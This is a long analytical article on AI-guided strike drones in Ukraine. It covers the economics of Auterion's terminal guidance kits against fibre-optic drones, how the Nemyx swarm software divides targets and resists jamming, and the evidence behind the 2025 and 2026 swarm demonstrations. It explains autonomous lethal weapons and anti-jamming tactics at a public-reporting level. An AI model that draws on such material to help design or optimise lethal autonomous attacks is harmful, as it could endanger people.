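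Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, including nearly 240,000 on soldiers, 62,000 on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy vehicles. By June 22, 2026, the 2026 total had passed 800,000, according to Oliynyk (2026). That is about 4,600 a day, twice the 2025 pace.

These totals don't show whether AI guidance contributed to the increase. The ministry's published figures do not separate guided drones from manual ones, and they include hits but not misses, so a doubling of the daily total could also come from flying twice as many drones. Dividing the 2025 strikes by the 3 million FPV drones delivered gives 27 percent, but this is not a hit rate. The strikes include those by bombers and other reusable drones, which can hit many targets each, and some of the FPV drones were still in storage at the end of the year.

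Auterion's contribution would be too small to see in these totals anyway. Even if Ukrainian crews had used all 33,000 kits in 2025 and never missed, the kits would have accounted for only 4 percent of that year's confirmed strikes.

No published hit rate for Auterion's own kits comes with a known number of flights. Even the perfect score reported in 2024 may not have come from combat, because The Decoder's summary of the article attributes the 100 percent to tests. When Auterion (2026) announced the order for 50,000 Shrike drones in July, it listed a helicopter, a rocket launcher and several kinds of armoured vehicle and artillery among the Shrike's confirmed targets. But deliveries of Shrikes with the kit had begun only that week, so the list is evidence for the drone and not for the guidance. After some 40,000 kits, the company must have some idea of how often they work, but it may have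 good reasons not to publish the figure, which would also interest Russia. Outsiders can only assume, without evidence, that Auterion's product performs roughly like its competitors'.

### What a hit costs

Each strike destroys the kit along with the drone, so the price per kit matters. Dividing $50 million by 33,000 kits gives about $1,515 each. The hardware itself may cost less, because a contract can also cover software, support and shipping, and the Skynode S board alone reportedly sold for a mid-three-digit sum in 2024.

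If an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15 times in 100 flights, a hundred drones cost $50,000 and each hit costs about $3,330. The same drone with a kit costs $2,015, about four times as much, so it must hit about 60 times in 100 to match that cost per hit. Whatever the starting hit rate, it must rise by the same factor as the price.

The combined price is realistic. The 2026 order for drones with the kit installed works out at about $2,050 per drone, including ground stations and overheads, according to Sawers (2026) in *Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with precision guidance tech*.

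The table applies the same calculation to other cases. The rates of 45 and 60 hits come from Bondar's "three to four times", and 75 is the middle of her range for guided drones. The $100 module is at the upper end of the price range The Fourth Law quoted to CSIS. The price and hit rate of the fibre-optic drone come from a Ukrainian commander whose account appears below.

| Drone | Price | Hits per 100 flights | Cost per hit |
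|---|---|---|---|
| Radio drone, flown by hand | $500 | 15 | $3,330 |
| With Auterion's kit | $2,015 | 45 | $4,480 |
| With Auterion's kit | $2,015 | 60 | $3,360 |
| With Auterion's kit | $2,015 | 75 | $2,690 |
| With a $100 module | $600 | 45 | $1,330 |
| With a $100 module | $600 | 75 | $800 |
| Fibre-optic drone, 10 km | $1,200 | 50 | $2,400 |

By this calculation, Auterion's kit saves money only if the more optimistic figures are right. It can't save money for a pilot who already hits more than 25 percent of the time, because breaking even would require a hit rate above 100 percent. A $100 module, by contrast, pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 15 percent to 18. If Auterion's kit really cost $500, its break-even rate would fall from 60 percent to 30. Auterion would need to show that its kit does something the cheaper modules don't, such as locking on from further away or working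 with several drones at once, but so far it has not published a comparison.

The calculation assumes that all targets are equally hard to hit, which is a serious weakness. A tank with a jammer on its turret may be almost impossible to hit with a manually flown drone. If the manual hit rate against such a tank is 5 percent, each hit costs $10,000, and a drone with the kit needs to hit only about 20 percent of the time to match that. If the manual rate is zero, no number of manually flown drones will hit the tank. A sensible commander would therefore save the kits for well-protected targets and use plain drones on trucks in the open. This would also lower the kit's measured hit rate, because the kits would be used only on the harder targets.

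Pilots' time is also missing. A crew that hits with 15% of its drones must fly 667 to score 100 hits, while a crew that hits with 60% must fly 167. At the 15 minutes per attack that Jajcay's team needed, that takes the first crew about 167 hours and the second about 42. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use automatic guidance in 30 minutes to a day, so the hours saved may not be a highly trained pilot's. Each flight also occupies a radio frequency and gives the Russians another chance to find the crew and shoot back.

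The Pentagon could have spent the same $50 million on 100,000 more drones at $500 each. At 15 hits per 100 flights, they would have produced 15,000 hits. Putting kits on 33,000 drones that Ukraine already had would add about the same number if the kits raised the hit rate from 15 percent to 60. But the extra 100,000 drones would also have needed people to fly them. For an army short of people, avoiding those flights is probably the best argument for the kit, and a stronger one than price.

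Guided drones, however, cannot reliably hit a tank's weak spots, and not every hit is a kill. If guided hits do less damage on average, a guided drone needs a higher hit rate than the table suggests.

### Cable instead of software

Both armies also used fibre-optic drones to counter jamming, and in 2025 Ukraine bought far more of these than of Auterion's kits. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia and Ukraine both turned to fibre-optic drones after having trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and the institute attributed Russia's success with the new version partly to its simplicity, since Russia could use it without waiting for a perfected algorithm.

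Ukrainian forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 through the Defence Ministry's purchasing agency, about eleven times the number of kits in Auterion's contract. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reported that by April 2026 they had received additional drones equal to more than 92 percent of that number. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025) cites a Russian manufacturer who said Russia was making more than 50,000 a month in 2025. He had an obvious interest in giving a large number, but Ukrainian officers agreed that Russia was ahead.

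One of them was the commander of the drone battalion in the Azov brigade, who goes by the call sign Yas. He told Altman (2025), in *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*, that a working fibre-optic drone had about a 50 percent chance of striking its target, while a radio drone's chance of reaching its target could drop to 30 percent. This is an experienced officer's estimate, not a measurement, and the estimate leaves out drones that don't work. Yas also switched between "striking" and "reaching" a target during the interview, although he explained that they are different. A drone can reach a house but fail to hit soldiers hiding in the cellar.

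A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, and it lets the crew and drone communicate without the radio signals that the enemy can detect from a radio drone. Yas called this "total radio silence". Hills and buildings don't block the picture either. The pilot can steer all the way to impact, choose a doorway or a thin piece of armour, and turn away if a civilian car appears. With terminal guidance, the pilot loses some of this control whenever the radio link fails.

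Drones can have a large effect on a campaign. Russian fibre-optic drones helped to make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk increasingly hard to hold during seven months of fighting, according to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. There is no public report of Auterion's kits having a comparable effect.

Even so, fewer than 5 percent of the drones in Yas's battalion in May 2025 used cable. He wanted more, but the good manufacturers had waiting lists of two or three months, and he did not want drones from the bad ones. Some early suppliers had resold Chinese components they didn't understand. The drones were also fragile. Rough handling could tear the fibre, make the pilot lose control, or set off the explosive, and an unskilled pilot would lose a lot of them.

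The limited range of fibre-optic drones was a weakness at first but has become less of one. Yas's battalion had used them effectively at up to 15 kilometres, and he said the Russians already had models that could reach 30. At the end of 2025 a Ukrainian company, Ptashka Drones, released combat footage of strikes that it said took place at up to 50 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*. But a longer cable weighs more, which leaves less capacity for explosives.

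In May 2025 a fibre-optic drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about $1,200, or $2,400 per hit at a 50 percent hit rate. That is less than the cost per hit with Auterion's kit, even at 75 hits in 100, but well above the figures for a $100 module. Fibre then became expensive as armies and data centre builders competed for it. The Ukrainian ministry said prices had risen and fluctuated by two to six times, and it began letting manufacturers adjust their contracts to match. 404 Media (2026) judged that fibre-optic drones were no longer nearly as cost-effective as three years earlier. Ukraine also imports its fibre from China and the West, according to DroneXL (2026), even though parliament passed tax and customs incentives for domestic production in June 2025.

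Jajcay found that a cable drone cost about twice as much as a similar radio drone, so perhaps $600 of the $1,200 goes on the cable and its equipment. If that part doubles in price, a hit costs roughly $3,600, slightly more than with a plain radio drone. If it rises sixfold, a hit costs roughly $8,400. That is surely too high, because the spool and electronics have not gone up as fast as the fibre, but the cable drone's cost advantage over Auterion's kit could easily disappear. A guidance computer also depends on imported parts, but it doesn't need dozens of kilometres of new fibre every few flights.

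The other constraint is the supply of trained pilots. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv had observed Russian units still flying mostly radio drones because they lacked trained operators for fibre-optic ones. Guidance software reduces the skill each pilot needs, but a crew with Auterion's kits can still attack only one target at a time as long as someone has to fly every drone to within sight of its target.

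## September to December 2025: software that lets one operator command several drones

On September 3, 2025, with most of the 33,000 kits still to be delivered to Ukraine, Auterion announced software that would let one operator command several drones. Auterion (2025) described the software, Nemyx, as an app that would let drones with a Skynode computer act as one group. The company said every kit going to Ukraine could take the app as an upgrade, so an army that had bought terminal guidance already owned computers that could run a swarm. In its coverage of a $130 million funding round that month, The Robot Report said Auterion now described itself as a former autopilot company that had become an operating system for "autonomous mass operations".

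### Why coordinate drones at all

Meier's main argument, which he made to Biggs, is that Western armies cannot have 10,000 FPV pilots. This is more convincing for Britain than for the United States. The US Army has about 450,000 soldiers on active duty, so 10,000 pilots would be roughly 2 percent of them, and the basic course takes Ukrainians about five weeks. The United States could train that many. For the British Army, with around 70,000 regular soldiers, 10,000 pilots would be one soldier in seven.

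Timing is another reason to have one operator command several drones, because ten pilots flying ten drones will struggle to make them arrive together. Suppose a gun crew protecting a convoy needs ten seconds to shoot down a drone. The crew can deal with drones that come 15 minutes apart, but if five come within ten seconds, it will probably stop only one or two. Army Recognition's *Auterion’s AI-Guided Swarm Drone Strike Test Signals the Future Battlefield* reports that Auterion makes this argument about armoured columns, including those with air defences. Arriving together helps against guns and missiles, which engage one target at a time, but not against a jammer, which can affect every drone in range at once.

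Biggs (2025) pointed out in *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions* that flying many drones by hand in a small area also risks collisions.

Auterion also had a commercial reason, since the much cheaper Ukrainian guidance modules did not obviously offer coordination. Meier told Biggs that he was starting to think about "drone magazines rather than drones", with commanders firing large numbers from launchers placed in advance. In October 2026 the company presented a vertical launcher for drones from different makers. CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx* (2026) calls this launcher Nemyx too.

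### How Nemyx divides up an attack

The fullest public description of the software comes from Meier's interview with Hambling for *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*. A central planning program organises the attack, and the operator clicks on the targets. Once the drones are on their way, the program only monitors them. Each drone carries its own copy of Nemyx, and the copies exchange messages to divide up the work.

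Each message contains the sending drone's position relative to the others, the target it is flying towards, and a "heartbeat", a signal repeated at short intervals to confirm that the drone is still working. The positions help prevent collisions. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains the general idea with "boids", simulated birds that follow three rules: stay close to the others, don't bump into them, and match their speed. A thousand boids following these rules look like a flock, although none leads it. Auterion has not said whether Nemyx uses rules of this kind. Such rules would keep a group together but could not divide targets among its members, so the drones also need to exchange their targets and heartbeats.

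Suppose an operator sends four drones against a rocket launcher, a howitzer and two trucks, in that order of priority. A soldier shoots down the drone heading for the launcher, and its heartbeat stops. The other three drones have already received its target, so the software can detect that no drone is now attacking the launcher. One of the drones heading for a truck turns towards the launcher instead. This leaves one truck, a lower-priority target, without a drone attacking it, but the operator does not have to notice the loss or launch a replacement. Four pilots could make the same correction by talking to one another, but it would take them longer, and each would be busy flying.

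Meier told Hambling that the drones attack targets "in priority order" and that another drone automatically takes over a lost drone's target. He did not say which drone takes over. The example assumes it is one assigned to a truck, but that is only the natural reading of his words. It is also unclear who sets the priorities. In the September announcement, Meier said the technology "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats", which suggests software can do at least some of the ranking.

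This method's weakness is that a drone's heartbeat can stop because its radio has failed, even though the drone is still flying. According to Meier, a drone that loses all communication "will use its best efforts to hit its target", so in the example, two drones might hit the launcher while one truck drives away. The attacker would waste a drone but suffer no other harm.

When one drone passes a target to another, the second drone might pick the wrong object if the target is, for example, one of several similar trucks. Terminal guidance follows an object as it appears to one camera, and a drone approaching from another direction sees a different side of it. Auterion has not published how Nemyx handles this or how often it succeeds.

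Meier also said that a certified safety system lets the operator arm and disarm the whole swarm at will. That can only be true while the operator's signal reaches the drones. He did not explain what the system does when a drone loses contact and continues its attack.

### Why links between drones are harder to jam

Auterion's claim about jamming relies on radio signals weakening with distance, which is also why a small jammer near the target can overpower a faraway pilot's signal. If two drones are 50 metres apart and both are 500 metres from a jammer, with every radio transmitting at the same power, each drone receives its neighbour's signal 100 times more strongly than the jammer's. The physics is sound, and Hambling accepts it.

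A jammer on a vehicle can overcome this advantage because it can have far more power than a small drone's radio. In this example, 100 times the power would be enough. The drones also have to fly towards the jammer. If two drones separate to attack vehicles 200 metres apart, and one comes within 20 metres of a jammer, the jammer's signal there is 100 times stronger than the other drone's, even if both transmit at the same power. The links are likely to fail in the last seconds of an attack on a well-protected target. By then each drone should be following its own target and can finish alone, but it can no longer receive a signal that a neighbour has crashed, so reassignment is most useful earlier in the flight.

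Short links between drones also don't solve the problem of the long link to the operator, who needs it to see the targets and call off an attack. The drones form a mesh network, in which each can relay messages from the others, so a drone at the back of the group, far from the jammer, might keep the rest in touch with the operator. That drone would still be exposed to any jamming that starts at the front line, a problem the Ukrainian manufacturers raised about terminal guidance.

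No outside body seems to have published a test of Nemyx under jamming, and there are no public figures for how often drones drop out of a swarm or how often another drone successfully takes over. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* also predicts that AI-powered swarms will help with jamming, but the three-nation experiment it describes tested how well the countries' systems shared data. In the Bloomberg feature that InternetUA carried, someone from another company in the Pentagon's swarm competition told Manson that getting the radio links right can be difficult.

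The possible size of a swarm is equally uncertain. Rozouvan, in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, quotes Meier as saying in January 2026 that the software "scales significantly beyond current tests". The largest of those tests involved about 20 drones. A swarm of 200 would send at least ten times as many messages over the same limited frequencies, and there would be many more chances for two drones to collide or pick the same target. The design may cope with this, but a test with 20 drones cannot establish that.

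Hambling wrote in January 2026 that Auterion was operating swarms of up to 22 drones and that this number was doubling every few months. A later report gives some reason to doubt that growth rate. Doubling every three or four months would have produced swarms of roughly 70 to 100 drones by mid-August, but Manson reported that month that the company had flown two swarms of 11.

### The demonstrations in Hawaii, near Munich and with the Marines

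Auterion released the September announcement with a video of several drones attacking each of two tanks at the same time. The company did not say in the announcement who watched the demonstration or whether the drones carried explosives.

The best documented use of this software took place in Hawaii in November, during a large US Army exercise. *How Auterion's Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025) gives the company's account. Auterion was invited after being named one of eight winners among 375 entrants in an Army technology competition. Its engineers fitted Skynode S and Nemyx to the Kestrel, a small quadcopter that soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division build themselves. The work took less than 24 hours, and within three days 20 Kestrels were flying with the software. The company trained five soldiers, who needed no piloting experience and were flying swarms from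 a single device within two hours.

In the exercise, a group of Kestrels targeted four light vehicles. The operator marked each vehicle in the video, and the drones carried out the rest of the task themselves.

Army sources confirm parts of this. Chief Warrant Officer John Crutcher, whose workshop makes the Kestrels, told Defense One that his team had redesigned the frame in 24 hours to fit the parts of a competition winner and "fly a swarm" (*Lightning Lab gives Pacific Army division drone-building capabilities on the front lines*, 2026). He was evidently talking about Auterion, although the article does not name the company. Bannister, an Army photographer, also recorded a Kestrel swarm demonstration on November 6 (*MFRC Drone Swarm Demo*, 2025). Another of Bannister's photographs from that day shows the division's most senior enlisted soldier explaining the drone to his counterpart from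 I Corps, a higher headquarters. There were military witnesses, but none of these Army accounts gives the number of drones or how many reached their targets, and the figure of 20 comes from Auterion.

Kirkendall contradicts himself about whether the swarm used live weapons. He calls the attack on the four vehicles a "simulated engagement", but later says the swarm "delivered live-fire effects". The attack was probably simulated. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the Florida test in January 2026 was "the first-ever kinetic drone swarm on U.S. soil", which would be false if armed Kestrels had attacked as a swarm in Hawaii two months earlier.

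The next demonstration, near Munich in December, was for an audience that Auterion described only as "government customers". It used eight FPV drones and two larger fixed-wing drones. Rozouvan reports that one manufacturer was the Dutch company DeltaQuad and that Meier would identify the other two only as German and Ukrainian. According to Auterion's announcement, the fixed-wing drones carried out reconnaissance and "longer range strikes", but Rozouvan mentions only reconnaissance. The announcement also refers to "human operators", so the event is not clear evidence that one person can command ten drones.

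Army Recognition describes published footage of quadcopters flying low over a snowy field, with several hitting an inflatable tank in quick succession. The hits are evidence of good timing, but the edited footage does not show how many attempts they took.

Meier told Rozouvan that all the FPV drones "were using payloads". A payload is anything a drone carries, including a dummy warhead. In the demonstration that Manson watched in 2026, Auterion's drones carried chalk charges that simulated explosives. Biggs called the Florida test the first live-fire test of Nemyx. If he was right, the payloads near Munich were not live warheads.

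Auterion presented the mixture of manufacturers as a world first, but its September announcement had already described a swarm of drones from several makers. The new element must therefore be the use of three manufacturers or the combination of FPV and fixed-wing drones. Connecting different makers' drones is useful to an army that buys airframes from several countries. However, all the drones ran Auterion's operating system, so this does not establish that Nemyx can work with a competitor's software. Biggs warned that such "open" systems often end up tying customers to one supplier, and that whoever controls the updates has real power over the users. Meier told Hambling that Auterion deposits its source code with third parties in the United States and Germany so that customers can maintain the software whatever happens to the company, which partly addresses this concern.

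Least is known about the largest swarm. Meier told Biggs in January 2026 that Auterion had "shown swarms of 22 systems in the US with the Marine Corps". He gave no date, place or targets, and the Marines do not seem to have given a public account. The 22 drones may have flown as the two groups of 11 that Manson later mentioned, although she could have meant another occasion.

Army Recognition mentions a Marine Corps event at Twentynine Palms, a base in California, where Auterion said its drones had made three "precision kinetic strikes" after only minutes of instruction. This may not have been the event with 22 drones. "Kinetic" normally implies a real weapon. However, three separate strikes by single drones would not be a swarm attack, so Auterion's claim is compatible with what the Pentagon official said about Florida. It is unknown whether any of the 22 drones carried a live warhead.

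### What counts as a swarm

Auterion uses "swarm" for all these events, and newspapers use it for almost any large drone attack. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) offers a stricter definition, under which the members of a swarm are autonomous, share one mission and need little human control. Taken literally, this would still include a hundred drones flying programmed routes to the same city, which Militarnyi rightly calls a salvo. The swarms in its examples differ from a salvo because the drones exchange information and change their behaviour as a group.

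The synchronised plan is between the two. The drones follow routes and timings that people have worked out to fit together, but they do not communicate in flight. To an observer on the ground, this can look exactly like a swarm. A practical test is how the other drones respond if one crashes halfway. In a swarm, at least one of them may do something different as a result, while in a salvo or a synchronised plan they all carry on as before.

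Russia's Shahed raids are the most common case that is hard to classify. The Shahed is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, and Russia now builds thousands each month. A raid can involve hundreds of them, mixed with cheap decoys and flying at different heights along different routes to overload Ukrainian air defences. Militarnyi found no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets after losses or reorganise an attack in flight, so these raids are salvos rather than swarms, though often extensively planned. Some decoys may relay radio signals, but that doesn't make a raid a swarm if no drone changes its behaviour in response.

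Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb involved more elaborate coordination, but it still does not qualify as a swarm attack because the drones did not coordinate with one another. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with 117 FPV drones. Trucks had carried the drones there in wooden sheds, and Scientific American reports that the drivers did not know what they were transporting. The article says the drones had programmed targets, while Ukrainian accounts at the time described pilots flying them remotely over mobile phone networks. The attack followed a synchronised plan that took 18 months to prepare. It was effective without swarm technology, and few swarms are likely to match its results.

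It is harder to determine whether Israel has used a drone swarm in combat. In the summer of 2021, New Scientist reported that Israeli forces had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza that May to find, identify and attack Hamas fighters, apparently the first such use in combat. Public accounts did not make clear whether the drones divided up the work among themselves, as a swarm in the strict sense would, or whether several operators flew them side by side while software combined their pictures. The evidence therefore supports calling it only a "reported swarm".

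The clearest example from combat is software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An operator chooses the target or area, and the drones then determine among themselves which attacks first and when. Militarnyi reports that they can also divide reconnaissance and strike roles, adjust their routes and react to losses. Ukrainian forces had been using the software for most of a year when an officer told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that his unit had used it more than 100 times.

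These groups are small. Militarnyi describes coordinating "three, eight, or even twenty-five" drones and calls current combat use tactical, meaning it affects local fights rather than the course of the war. The evidence comes mainly from Swarmer and its users, and there is no published hit rate. But if the accounts are right, Swarmer's drones were fighting as swarms before Auterion announced Nemyx.

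Nemyx meets the definition if it works as Meier describes. The 2025 demonstrations are weaker evidence, because no published account mentions a drone taking over the target of one that had crashed. Four Kestrels could fly to four marked vehicles without communicating if each had its own terminal guidance. Keeping them apart in the air would take some coordination, but planning separate routes could provide it.

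Nemyx had also not reached combat, according to the latest public accounts. In January 2026, Hambling thought Ukraine might use it within a few months. In April, Rozouvan (2026), in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*, still described swarming as a feature of drones that Auterion and a Ukrainian partner planned to deliver. In August, Meier told Manson that drones with Auterion's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. That total is a much better guide to how widely crews have used the company's guidance than the "hundreds" of strikes in which AI helped pick out the target. But according to Manson, Auterion's drones in Ukraine were still attacking one at a time.

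## January 2026: the live-fire test in Florida

In the Camp Blanding test, a group of drones attacked together with live warheads, which had not clearly happened in any of Auterion's 2025 demonstrations. Nobody has published a test report, so the best sources are Auterion's press release, a Pentagon video, and DefenseScoop's article, which describes the video and quotes a Pentagon official. In all three, one operator sent several armed drones against several targets and the explosions came almost together, but the accounts differ on several other details.

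### What happened on the range

In the video, as DefenseScoop describes it, a small group of troops launches four FPV drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone acts as a "leader" and guides the other three to their targets, which blow up in "synchronized pops". The official said that a single operator commanded the drones, which were connected by a common communication system and struck almost simultaneously.

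Auterion says that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and that the software flew the drones from formation to final approach. It does not say whether the operator authorised the strikes one by one or all at once, or whether anyone could have called a drone back once its strike was authorised.

Kraken Kinetics, a weapons company, provided the warheads, which Auterion describes as designed to defeat heavy armour. DefenseScoop's article also names Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian maker of radio and navigation equipment for drones, which Auterion's release doesn't mention. Given its products, Sine Engineering may have supplied part of the "common communication system", but no account describes its role.

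The US National Drone Association, which runs drone competitions between the armed services, helped to administer the event. It already knew the range, where soldiers had competed in December 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Drone Team advances tactics at drone crucible competition*. The association's president, Nathan Ecelbarger, told DefenseScoop that red tape prevented this kind of testing at many American bases and that Camp Blanding's leadership had been "incredible partners". He said the association had borrowed concepts from the Marine Corps Attack Drone Team, the Marines' centre for FPV training and experiments.

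### Where the accounts differ

| Detail | Auterion and Meier | Pentagon official and DefenseScoop |
|---|---|---|
| Date | No test date; release datelined January 13 and posted January 19 | January 8 |
| Number of drones | Three | Four, one of them a leader |
| Kind of drone | One reference design | Three different types |
| Role of the troops | "Observed" the test (some copies say "conducted") | Launched the drones and "participated" |
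| Use of AI | Software flew the drones "autonomously" | Official did not say whether or how |
| What was new | A "global first" | The first on US soil |

The test almost certainly took place on January 8, the date DefenseScoop gives for the scenes in the Pentagon's own video. Several trade reports put it on January 13, including Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (2026), and Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* (2026). Rozouvan was still using that date in April. But in Auterion's release, January 13 appears only in the dateline, which gives the place and date of the announcement. The two dates are easy to confuse because the release includes a quote from Meier that begins "Today,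 we proved".

It is unlikely that there were two tests five days apart, because the Pentagon official and Auterion both described a first-of-its-kind test with one operator, at the same range and as part of the same Pentagon programme. The trade reports all seem to rely on the same release, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

The drone counts are easier to reconcile. Auterion may have counted only the three drones that struck, while DefenseScoop also counted a fourth that led them. That would fit DefenseScoop's remark that only "some" of the drones carried explosives.

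It is unclear why the swarm had a leader. Meier told Hambling that drones running Nemyx divide the work by exchanging messages, and a group like that should not need one drone to guide the rest. Perhaps the fourth drone gave the operator a view of the tanks or relayed the radio signal. If the other three depended on it, shooting it down might have ended the attack. There is also no public information on whether software or a person flew it. If a person steered it by hand, the attack still needed a pilot, but only one for three weapons.

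The disagreement about types matters for Auterion's claim that its software works across manufacturers. A reference design is a template that different companies can build and adapt, so the official might have counted three makers' versions of one template as three types, while Meier counted them as one design. The most likely template is the one in Auterion's *SLM-10* (2025), a brochure for a ten-inch quadcopter. Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* reports that the label "SLM-10" appears on the company's footage of an attack over a snowy field, but no public source confirms that this model flew in Florida. Auterion's release mentions the earlier multi-manufacturer demonstration near Munich but does not claim that the Florida drones came from several makers. Auterion is keen to promote its software's compatibility across manufacturers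 and would probably have mentioned this, so the omission slightly favours the view that the drones were much alike.

The press release on Auterion's website says that airmen, soldiers, sailors and marines "observed" the operation, but the copies in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) and the trade magazine Defense and Munitions say they "conducted" it. The versions are otherwise almost identical, and all have a later line about "observers from across the Department of War". Outlets normally print a release as they receive it, so Auterion may have corrected its page afterwards, but it has not explained the difference.

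According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon official said special operations forces, Air Force bomb-disposal specialists and Marines took part in the test rather than just watching it. They may have handled the explosives, launched the drones, commanded the attack, or done all of these. No account identifies the operator. That matters because Meier's slogan for the test was "One soldier. Three targets. One coordinated strike," and the case for the product rests on ordinary soldiers being able to use it. A Marine with two hours' training at the controls would be stronger evidence of that than a company engineer.

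The two sides' accounts of AI contradict each other less than they seem to. Auterion's description of the attack uses "autonomous" and "autonomously" but never "AI", which it uses only for the Pentagon programme and in the paragraph about the company. Drones can stay in formation without AI in the usual sense, but tracking a tank on video usually requires it. AI therefore probably steered the final approach if the drones used Auterion's standard terminal guidance. The official may not have known this, or may not have had permission to say it. The Pentagon has not confirmed even the software's name, and DefenseScoop wrote only that the drones "appear" to have used Nemyx.

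### A "global first"

Auterion headlined its release "Global First in Combat Drone Swarms". In the text, it made the narrower claim that no company had previously shown one operator hitting several targets with small, expendable drones and live warheads.

Ukrainian forces had already used Swarmer's software to coordinate drone attacks on Russian troops before the Camp Blanding test, which was not combat, so the headline is wrong. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, the Greek newspaper's version of the Wall Street Journal report on those attacks, describes a typical mission with three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs. The operator gives the drones an area to search and orders them to attack when they find a Russian position. The reconnaissance drone then maps a route for the bombers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone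 swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) carried the same report in September 2025, four months before the Florida test. By that September, one unit had already used the software more than 100 times.

The narrower claim might be true, but only because of its qualifications. Ukrainian soldiers carried out those attacks, while Auterion's wording refers to demonstrations by companies. Swarmer's bombers can fly home, so they are not expendable in the way FPV drones are. Most of the missions seem to have targeted one trench, and three people ran each mission. A buyer who wants to know whether one small team can attack with several coordinated drones would learn more from 100 attacks on a real enemy than from these distinctions.

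The Turkish defence company STM provides a closer comparison. In July 2025 it released footage of six of its Kargu attack drones flying in formation and making a coordinated attack, and said they carried armour-piercing and anti-personnel warheads (STM, 2025). The warheads were probably inert, because STM (2026) later described another test as the first in which its swarm had worked with live detonations. The July footage is therefore probably not an earlier example of what Auterion claimed.

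STM announced that later test on January 27, 2026, eight days after Auterion published its release. Twenty Kargus hit their targets at a range near Ankara, in a much larger attack than the one in Florida. According to TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike*, a single operator supervised the swarm, which split into three groups that attacked at the same time. STM claimed only that it was a first for Turkey. If the Turkish test took place before January 8, the date of the Florida test, Auterion's narrower claim is also false.

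The Pentagon official's claim that this was the first armed swarm on US soil is the most defensible. The US had flown drone swarms before. To Vima reports that in 2016 three US jets released more than 100 small drones, which the Pentagon said made decisions collectively. Those drones did not attack anything with explosives.

Being first also does not make the test a breakthrough. Auterion did useful engineering in Florida, but at least one competitor had already used similar technology in a war. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, argues that it is "not technically challenging" to give drones under one operator some ability to respond to threats automatically. Swarmer's experience suggests that it takes more work than that. At one stage its drones exchanged so much information that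 they overloaded their own network.

### A "contested" test against inflatable tanks

Auterion says the test proved the last part of the kill chain "in a contested, operationally realistic environment". In military usage, "contested" means that an enemy is trying to stop you, for example by jamming your radios or shooting at your drones. No account of the Florida test mentions either. Auterion sells its products largely on their resistance to jamming, so it would have had good reason to mention any jamming the swarm faced.

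The Pentagon's own requirements give a better idea of what "swarm" should mean. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the military's Swarm Forge programme asked for swarms that can navigate without satellite signals and communicate under electronic attack, with control spread across the group so that losing one drone would not stop the others. No public evidence shows that the Florida test examined any of these abilities.

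Inflatable tanks were reasonable targets for part of the test. They are cheap and expendable, and they look enough like real tanks on camera that armies use them as decoys. Hitting one is a fair test of whether a drone can find a target in its camera image and steer into it, at least in good light. But it doesn't show what the warhead would do to armour. Inflatable tanks also have no crew to shoot back, switch on a jammer or drive behind cover, and the published accounts don't mention any of the targets moving.

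Three hits are also a small sample. If each drone had a 50 percent chance of hitting, all three would hit in one test out of eight. At 37 percent, all three would hit in about one test out of 20. The true rate may be far higher, but Auterion has not said how many practice runs came before the one on video or how they ended. Auterion lists a "validated" ratio of one operator to N targets among the test's achievements, but the test is evidence only for N equals three.

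Auterion goes much further in its release, claiming that a small unit with such drones can now stop armoured columns, which used to take aircraft, artillery or a whole brigade's weapons. An American tank company has 14 tanks. If half the drones hit, and one hit always stops a tank, an attacker would need about 28 drones to stop the company. That is more than the 22 that Auterion says it has flown in one swarm, and these assumptions are generous for small drones attacking tanks that have jammers and guns. A test against three inflatable tanks is not evidence for the claim, though it might turn out to be true of a later version.

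### What Ukraine had proved

Auterion ends its account of the test with the 30,000 kits it had shipped to Ukraine, but does not say that those kits had fought as swarms. A reader who goes straight from "autonomous swarms" to the number of kits could easily assume they had. Some coverage strengthens that impression. Army Recognition, for example, reasoned in its report on the test that the "underlying hardware and software" had been through real combat in Europe.

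Auterion's guidance kits for Ukraine contain the same family of computer as the Florida drones, and crews in Ukraine had used the terminal guidance against real vehicles, in bad weather and under jamming. Their experience is relevant to the last few hundred metres of the Florida attack, but not to formation flying, dividing up targets or timing several impacts. Those were the new parts, and Auterion's only evidence for them came from its own demonstrations.

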